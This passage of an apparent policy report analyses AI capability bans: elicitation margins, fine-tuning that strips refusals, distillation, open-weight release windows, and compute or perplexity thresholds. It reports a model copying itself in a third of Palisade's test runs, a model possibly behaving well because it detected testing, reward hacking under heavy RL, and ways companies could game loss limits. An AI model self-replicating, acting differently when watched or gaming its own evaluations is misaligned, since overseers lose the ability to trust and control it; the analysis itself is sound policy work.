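| Half | 12 | 93% | Under 0.1% |
| Half | 6 | 22% | 15% |
| All | 12 | 15% | 5% |
| All | 6 | 0.1% | 74% |

When testers bring out only half of what a model can do, the margin is useful because without it they almost always miss the dangerous model. When they bring out everything, the same margin gets the lawful model banned about three times in four. The right margin depends on the size of the elicitation gap, which nobody knows for a new model. A regulator that raises its elicitation standard should also shrink its margin, or it will correct for under-elicitation twice.

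Companies already build safety margins into their safeguards. Anthropic set the cyber filters on Opus 5.5 to block more than necessary while it worked on their accuracy, as it had on Fable 5.1. A ban that is too strict takes the whole model away from everyone, whereas an overly strict filter blocks some answers for some users, and the company can loosen it later.

### Repeat testing

Regulators could also retest a model as people discover better ways to use it. If a single success counts as a breach, a model with a 0.5% success rate has a 74% chance of passing one round of 60 attempts, but only a 30% chance of passing four rounds. Repeating the same prompts only makes the result depend less on luck, so each round would also need new elicitation methods to narrow the gap between what testers can get the model to do and what it is capable of.

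Each round is also another chance to ban a lawful model by mistake. In the third row of the table, that chance is 5% per test, or about 40% over ten tests. Inspectors could avoid this by pooling the results of all ten rounds, because a model with a 12% success rate would almost never reach 20% over 600 attempts. But pooling can hide a dangerous capability. If a new prompt raises a model's success rate from 5% to 50% in the tenth round, the pooled rate is still under 10%. A regulator would have to look at each elicitation method separately and confirm a surprising result with fresh attempts before acting.

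Repeat testing works best for models that stay on a company's servers, since the developer can withdraw them if a later test finds a dangerous capability. For open-weight models, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends elicitation testing before release. Repeat testing would also leave businesses unsure whether a model they had built products on would still be legal next year.

### Who has to prove it?

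When the tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, and the Beijing statement places it on developers. The case for this is partly practical, since a developer knows its model best and has the computers to test it. It also gives the developer a reason to search thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. If the regulator had to prove that a model has them, the developer would benefit from every one it failed to find.

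The objection is that no amount of testing can prove that a model lacks an ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but don't show that a model has a dangerous hidden capability. If developers had to rule out every possible dangerous capability, they could not legally release any capable model, even a harmless one.

The law would therefore also have to specify how strong the proof must be. Suppose a law had banned models that could fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the developer of Mythos 5 could have relied on METR's opinion, in its June evaluation, that the model probably lacked this ability. But the developer would probably have lost if it had to show this with 95% confidence, because METR had no upper bound on the model's abilities.

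A legislature could place the burden of proof on developers only when a model scores above a safety margin, which would spare developers of weaker models the expense. It could also demand stronger proof for open-weight models, because nobody can undo a mistaken release. A wrongly banned model can still go on sale once there is better evidence, although a small developer might go out of business before then.

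## What if a model that passed is fine-tuned or otherwise changed later?

A test result applies to one model, with the software and computing time that inspectors gave it. Other people can change all of these after release, often cheaply. The developer's ability to respond depends largely on whether it has published the weights.

### How a lawful model can become an unlawful one

Someone can fine-tune a model, build better software around it, or let it use more computation on each task. They can also train a different model on its answers, which is called distillation.

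| Change | Who usually makes it | What it costs | If the model is hosted | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A business adapting the model, a hobbyist or a criminal | Roughly a hundred dollars to several million | The developer runs the job, so it can inspect the data and refuse | The developer cannot see or stop it |
| Better software | Any programmer | Mostly working time | The developer sees the requests but not the software, and can suspend the account | The developer cannot see or stop it |
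| More run-time computation | Any user | Rises with the number of attempts | The developer sees the volume and can cap it | Only the user's hardware limits it |
| Distillation | Usually a rival developer | The price of the answers plus a training run | The developer may notice bulk use and end access, but has no control over the finished copy | The developer cannot see or stop it |

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which exposes an ability the model already had, or it can teach the model something new. Under a ban that covers the weights, only new abilities can make a lawful model unlawful, because the ban already disregards refusals when judging a model. Teaching a model a difficult skill usually takes more work than removing its refusals, since somebody has to collect good data.

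Better software and more computation can give a model new abilities without changing its weights. Both contribute to the elicitation gap, but an inspector can't test a model with an agent program that nobody has written yet. A legislature would have to decide whether a model can become illegal because a third party has published a better program for it. If it can, developers would be liable for work they had no part in, and if it can't, models could gain forbidden abilities and stay legal.

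Distillation produces a new model with a new owner, so the original developer may have complied with every rule. It is also hard to limit who gets access to the original model's answers. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Current US export law does not forbid this.

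A distilled copy may lack some of the original's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much weaker at cyberattacks than the leading American models. This hypothesis would make sense if the American companies' filters had kept Moonshot from getting the relevant answers.

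### The last chance to stop an open-weight model

Anthropic disabled two hosted models for all its customers after a US directive in June 2026. Nobody could do the same to an open-weight model after publication, so it would have to be stopped before then.

The time between a model's announcement and the release of its weights can be short. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's cyber capabilities. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the release of the weights as still to come. The Decoder reports that the model helped with attack tasks and that its safeguards did not block the requests. Neither institute had the power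 to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights. A government with that power would have had eleven days to test the model, reach a decision and defend it in court.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models in late 2026 range from about two months to ten. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

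Other measures give longer lags. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The gap may look smaller on public tests because some developers train on material resembling them. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

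For a government enforcing a capability ban, the lag is roughly the time it has to act after the first hosted model with a forbidden ability appears and before the first downloadable one does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical cyber threshold around September 2026. If the cyber lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear in spring 2027. Weaker open models can already do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

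### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that tests before an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

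The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. Further training brought refusals close to zero without harming general performance. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at cybersecurity. The biology version was trained with a web browser and data collected from experts, and the cybersecurity version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

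The main comparison for gpt-oss was OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High level of risk. For biology, the comparison used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, and also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

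In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level, and in simulated networks all the models, including o3, failed every task without hints. More computation at run time didn't help much either. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker working in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

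OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level, and the company published the weights.

### Could a law require this test?

The study is a good reason for a legal test to examine the version of a model that an attacker could make by fine-tuning, as well as the released one. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' score. An inspector who tested only the released version would have recorded no ability. Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, so the released model probably already had much of the ability.

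The study is less useful for deciding what should count as a pass. Part of OpenAI's argument was that other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss on most biology tests, so publishing it would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such small increases can add up, so a capability ban would need a fixed limit, whatever is already available. (They did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which is the safer direction in which to be wrong.)

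The result also depends on the assumed attacker. A law would have to specify the attacker's budget, skill and data, since a foreign government could spend far more than a few million dollars and a lone criminal far less. Wallace and colleagues list several things a determined attacker might do better, including collecting more data and building more elaborate agent software. They did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A regulator enforcing a ban on self-improving systems would also have to test for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left it out because they thought the model was far from the High level and that a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

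OpenAI also designed the test, carried it out and judged the result. A regulator probably couldn't repeat the test without similar training software and staff, but it could send outside experts to supervise the developer's work. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford a test costing several million, but most universities can't. A legislature could require the test only for models that exceed some lower score on cheaper tests.

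No test of this kind can cover methods that people invent later. If somebody finds a much better way to fine-tune gpt-oss in 2027, the 2025 result will be out of date, but the weights will still be public.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can try to make an ability hard to restore by never teaching it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models (6.9 billion parameters each) from scratch and filtered biology related to weapons out of the training data for some of them. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about one document in twelve. A second version used a classifier, a small model, to check whether some of the flagged documents were really a concern. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably harm unrelated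 abilities.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still resisted the attempt substantially, whereas fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, which many businesses do with no bad intentions, did not bring the knowledge back either.

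Filtering did not stop a model from using information supplied with the question. Adding a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics helped, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can easily find the documents may not need the model. This is only partly reassuring, since a novice may be able to find a paper but not understand it.

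The result may not carry over to the largest models, and the tests measured knowledge of biology rather than the ability to make anything. OpenAI also tried a much milder version with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn a great deal from half of a large collection.

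The weakness could be useful for hosted models. A developer could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a database where the model can look it up. This would reduce one of the main drawbacks of a capability ban, although the model and database together might still breach a ban that covers the whole system.

Filtering is probably less effective for hacking than for biology because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which customers want. Wallace and colleagues observed that most of gpt-oss's failures on cyber tasks came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly or giving up too early. As developers fix those weaknesses, models will probably get better at hacking even without specialized data. Filtering could also lower a model's score without making the model lawful. If it cut a hypothetical model's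 score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, a ban set at 50% would still cover the model.

### Who is responsible after a change?

In the European Union, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on the duties of a provider, the law's term for the responsible developer, if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Under the EU's guidelines, a modification that takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model indicates such a change. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute fixed thresholds.

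The rule applies only to changes made by someone other than the original provider. If the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result legally remains the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). An outside modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has duties only for the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

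The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows how far below. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the number of tokens. The model's size doesn't change during fine-tuning, so the share of compute is simply the ratio of the token counts:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. An attacker would have to do about 600 times as much fine-tuning to reach a third of the compute used to train the original model. Even the attacker in OpenAI's study, with millions of dollars to spend, would normally stay well below that share for a model that cost hundreds of millions to train.

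Several modifiers could also cross the line together even if none crossed it alone. If four firms each fine-tuned the previous firm's version with 10% of the original compute, their modifications would total 40%, but on a plain reading no firm would have become a provider.

The threshold makes sense for sparing a company that adapts a model for customer service from a large developer's obligations. It would work badly as part of a capability ban, because the amount of compute is a poor guide to which abilities the modifier added. Since one third is only an indication, an authority could still argue that a change that used little compute had significantly altered a model's capabilities. The Commission's description of the threshold would make that argument harder to win.

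A capability ban could instead apply to anyone who gives a model a forbidden ability, however little compute they use. The UK's new offence on tools for making child abuse images similarly covers people who adapt software as well as those who make it. But that offence depends on the tool's purpose. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on virology papers might break a pure capability ban without knowing it, unless the law required knowledge or recklessness. People who modify models anonymously would also be hard to find.

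The original developer is easier to identify, and a legislature could make it responsible for changes that were reasonably foreseeable when it published the weights. A worst-case fine-tuning test would then be evidence of what the developer could have foreseen. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a related argument about the US review of AI risks, which leaves out open-weight models. It opposes banning open models but says there is no reason to exempt their developers from reducing foreseeable risks.

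### Where export controls can still work

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once weights are public. He thinks export controls can still help, "but only at the right chokepoints", places where a government can still block access. This approach focuses on the people and services around the downloaded file rather than the file itself.

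Restricting the publication of model weights is an obvious option, since a file that anyone can download is also available abroad. The United States has so far chosen not to do this. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the country's January 2025 controls on model weights excluded open-weight models. The government began withdrawing those controls that May. In 2026 it debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

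An American ban on publication would not bind Moonshot. China's government could restrict its own companies, and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Uren also expected Washington to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Being listed could slow a company's work on its next model, but would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

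Governments can also control the computers on which people modify and run models. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes a US bill that defines cloud services to include those that let a customer train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. A cloud company has a contract with each customer and can close an account, whereas the publisher of a model may not know who has downloaded it.

Such controls would mostly affect attackers who wanted to fine-tune on the scale of OpenAI's study and anyone running the largest models, which need several expensive processors. They would have much less effect on a small model running on its user's own machine. They also come too late to prevent someone from having a forbidden model, though they can make it harder to use.

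Controls on access to hosted models could limit distillation before a copy exists. A government could extend its restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of listed companies, which would close the gap the Atlantic Council describes. The developer would still have to recognise a customer collecting answers to train a rival, which is difficult because ordinary businesses also send very large numbers of requests.

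Just Security, an American law and policy journal, published a more sceptical view in August 2026. It argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when open-weight releases and fine-tuning communities spread innovation around the world. A delay helps more against some dangers than others. Software companies could use several months to repair flaws that a new model can exploit, but a vaccine against an engineered virus might take longer to develop and distribute.

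## Can one number, such as training compute, stand in for capability?

Tests of a model's abilities are slow and open to dispute, and people may later find ways to make the model do more than it did in testing. Legislators have therefore so far mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because it is easier to check. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different number, which measures how well a model predicts text.

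### Counting operations

A regulator can learn a model's training compute before the model exists, because the developer has to plan and pay for it in advance, whereas capability can only be tested later. The compute figure also doesn't depend on the testers' skill, and a court can check it against records of chips and running time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, describes compute thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It advises policymakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as update the number.

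For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* is the number in use.

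Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An inspector can check such a claim against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each carried out 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need about 69 days to reach this total. If the company's records showed the chips had been busy for six months, the inspector could ask what else the company had been training.

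### What the legal thresholds trigger

Llama 3.1 405B is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the model lacks such capabilities despite its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

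California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. These developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

Neither threshold is a ban, because a company may train a model of any size if it carries out the duties. A badly placed threshold therefore causes some unnecessary paperwork or leaves some models unexamined. If the same number defined a ban, misplacing it would change which models could legally exist.

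### Getting more from the same compute

Compute is a good guide to capability only while developers use similar methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much the methods improved. They trained small models using the publicly known designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

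If the two gains multiply, developers in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute they would have needed in 2019, a drop of nearly half every year. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the gains may differ for large models. The experiments also leave out anything companies have kept secret.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Relying on that threshold had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which McCandlish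 expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the disclosure is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. California's threshold may therefore still cover Anthropic's strongest models. But backslashN was worried about the future of international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Lowering the threshold tenfold would help, but at the rate Patel and Han's figures imply, better methods would cancel out the change in under four years.

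Distillation weakens the link further. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens of another model's answers would take about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, under 4% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Small models can already have abilities that campaigners want to ban. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself to another machine in a third of Palisade's test runs. Its developer could have trained it on 60 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Meta used for Llama, without reaching the threshold.

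Users can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each task, which adds nothing to its training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B could write a million tokens of reasoning using about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one 47-millionth of its training compute. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, depend on this extra computation. Epoch AI finds that progress in AI capabilities sped up around the time these models appeared.

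### Pachocki's proposal

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In the later stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage went. Evaluators give the model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability *pᵢ* that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

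loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and each can be calculated from the other, so a limit on one also limits the other.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, argues for using perplexity to compare developers' progress and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) links the proposal's timing to METR's report on Anthropic's faster research and to an unreleased Anthropic model's proof of the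 Riemann hypothesis that week.

Perplexity has some advantages over both compute and ordinary benchmarks. It reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which lower perplexity even if compute stays the same. Models can't reach full marks on it the way they have on many benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, so it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet.

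OpenAI published its own measurements of loss, also called log-perplexity, for 13 models on a fixed sample of its internal code. The loss starts at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

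In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models improved rapidly in that time, so most of the progress must have come from the later stage of training. The figures also came from a small sample of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the recent sharp fall was partly a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz thought possible but doubtful.

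In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The essay calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It proposes what to measure but leaves out most of what a regulator would need. As Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

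### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's composite capability index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, gives these figures:

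| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit on loss could even block a weaker model and allow a stronger one. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

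Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model that predicts text very well is probably capable, but one that predicts it less well may be too.

OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, but composite indices show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This is only a hypothesis, from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. But if it's right, a regulator couldn't assume that a given fall in loss always means the same gain in ability.

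The figures in the table can't be compared between companies either, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Claude's 0.279 therefore doesn't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well as GPT-4o.

This problem looks fixable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Evaluators could then measure loss per character instead of per token. But a company facing a limit would benefit from doing badly on the dataset, perhaps by leaving similar text out of its training data.

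### Making a good model look worse

Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could game the measure. Toward the end of pretraining, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, add other training goals alongside prediction, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting tokens in order. Any of these changes could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse.

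Companies could game a threshold based on pretraining loss at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan argues that a composite index is harder to game in this way. To lower its score on the index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to write the letter Z. Whenever the test text contained a Z, the model would give the correct token zero probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's loss and perplexity would both be infinite, and it would comply with any limit based on them. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler versions would be harder to identify. A company might have good technical reasons for changing its training method, and Larsen and colleagues admit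 that it may be unclear what counts as gaming.

One proposal is for auditors to read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to bring out any prediction ability the company has hidden. This would probably catch the worst cases, but the result would depend on how hard the auditors tried to elicit the ability, which is the problem a simple number was supposed to avoid.

### Would a limit on loss lead to riskier training?

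The third drawback is that companies that couldn't improve pretraining could instead take a smaller, cheaper model and use much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy optimisation can teach the model to raise its score instead of doing the task properly.

As evidence, Kaplan cites misalignment scores (lower is better) from an automated audit of four recent models. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining therefore behaved better after similar later training.

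Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Four models from one company are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 was also the best of them at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well only because it detected the test. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would change.

OpenAI is more worried about the opposite danger. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects the AI models that do the monitoring to improve as well. It is hard to tell from the published evidence which danger is greater.

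A limit on loss might also fail to stop the development that most worries both companies. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even stronger systems.

While the limit is in force, companies could keep looking for better ways to train models, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. If the limit were later lifted, or one company broke it, these unused discoveries could allow very fast progress. Someone could also steal them before then.

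Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think a delay is useful even if progress later partly catches up, and that companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. But they would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too, and they think a lasting slowdown would need more than a limit on perplexity.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a composite index of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work humans still do. Evaluators embedded in each company would check the results.

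The best-known composite is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50% on the benchmark. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. Evaluators can therefore compare the capability of two models tested on different benchmarks, and can add harder benchmarks as old ones become too easy.

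The index is still too imprecise for a strict legal limit. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence range of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. A limit of 153 would ban Gemini 3 Pro and allow GPT-5.2, even though their ranges overlap too much to tell reliably which is more capable.

Kaplan's figures come from Anthropic's own version, which is even less suitable for a court. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the institute, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones. In Kaplan's comparison, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings.

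A composite also measures general ability, whereas most proposed red lines concern specific abilities. A model excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else would get a mediocre score. Kaplan's other two measures relate more closely to particular dangers, but they are harder to reduce to a number. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic still left a wide range of estimates for the speed-up in research.

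Even so, the composite can show how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its released ones, which a rule applied only at release would miss. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, its best released model. 机器之心 notes that this gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Should a proxy define the ban?

The best argument for writing a proxy such as training compute into the ban itself is that a compute limit can stop a training run before it starts. Testers can show that a model has a forbidden ability only after the model exists, which may be too late if the danger could begin inside the company, before release.

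This argument works best for a temporary slowdown. If governments want all frontier development to pause for six months, the limit doesn't have to match any particular ability, and any mistakes it causes last only as long as the pause. Anthropic didn't need a capability threshold when it decided in late November to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

The link between the proxy and the danger is too weak to support a lasting ban on a specific ability. A compute limit low enough to cover a 27-billion-parameter model that can copy itself would also cover many harmless models. A limit on loss would have banned GPT-4.5 before it banned o3. A company could also challenge the ban in court, arguing that its model lacked the ability, and it would often be right.

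Proxies are much better suited to deciding which models to test than which to ban, because a developer loses some time and money from a mistaken test but the whole product from a mistaken ban. High training compute, low pretraining loss or a high composite score could each be enough to require testing. None of these measures should be used to exempt a model, since a limit on loss would have allowed o3 and a limit on compute could allow a distilled model. Regulators would also need the power to test a model below every threshold when they have other reasons to suspect it, much as the European Commission can already designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk.

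## How well have export controls based on technical thresholds worked?

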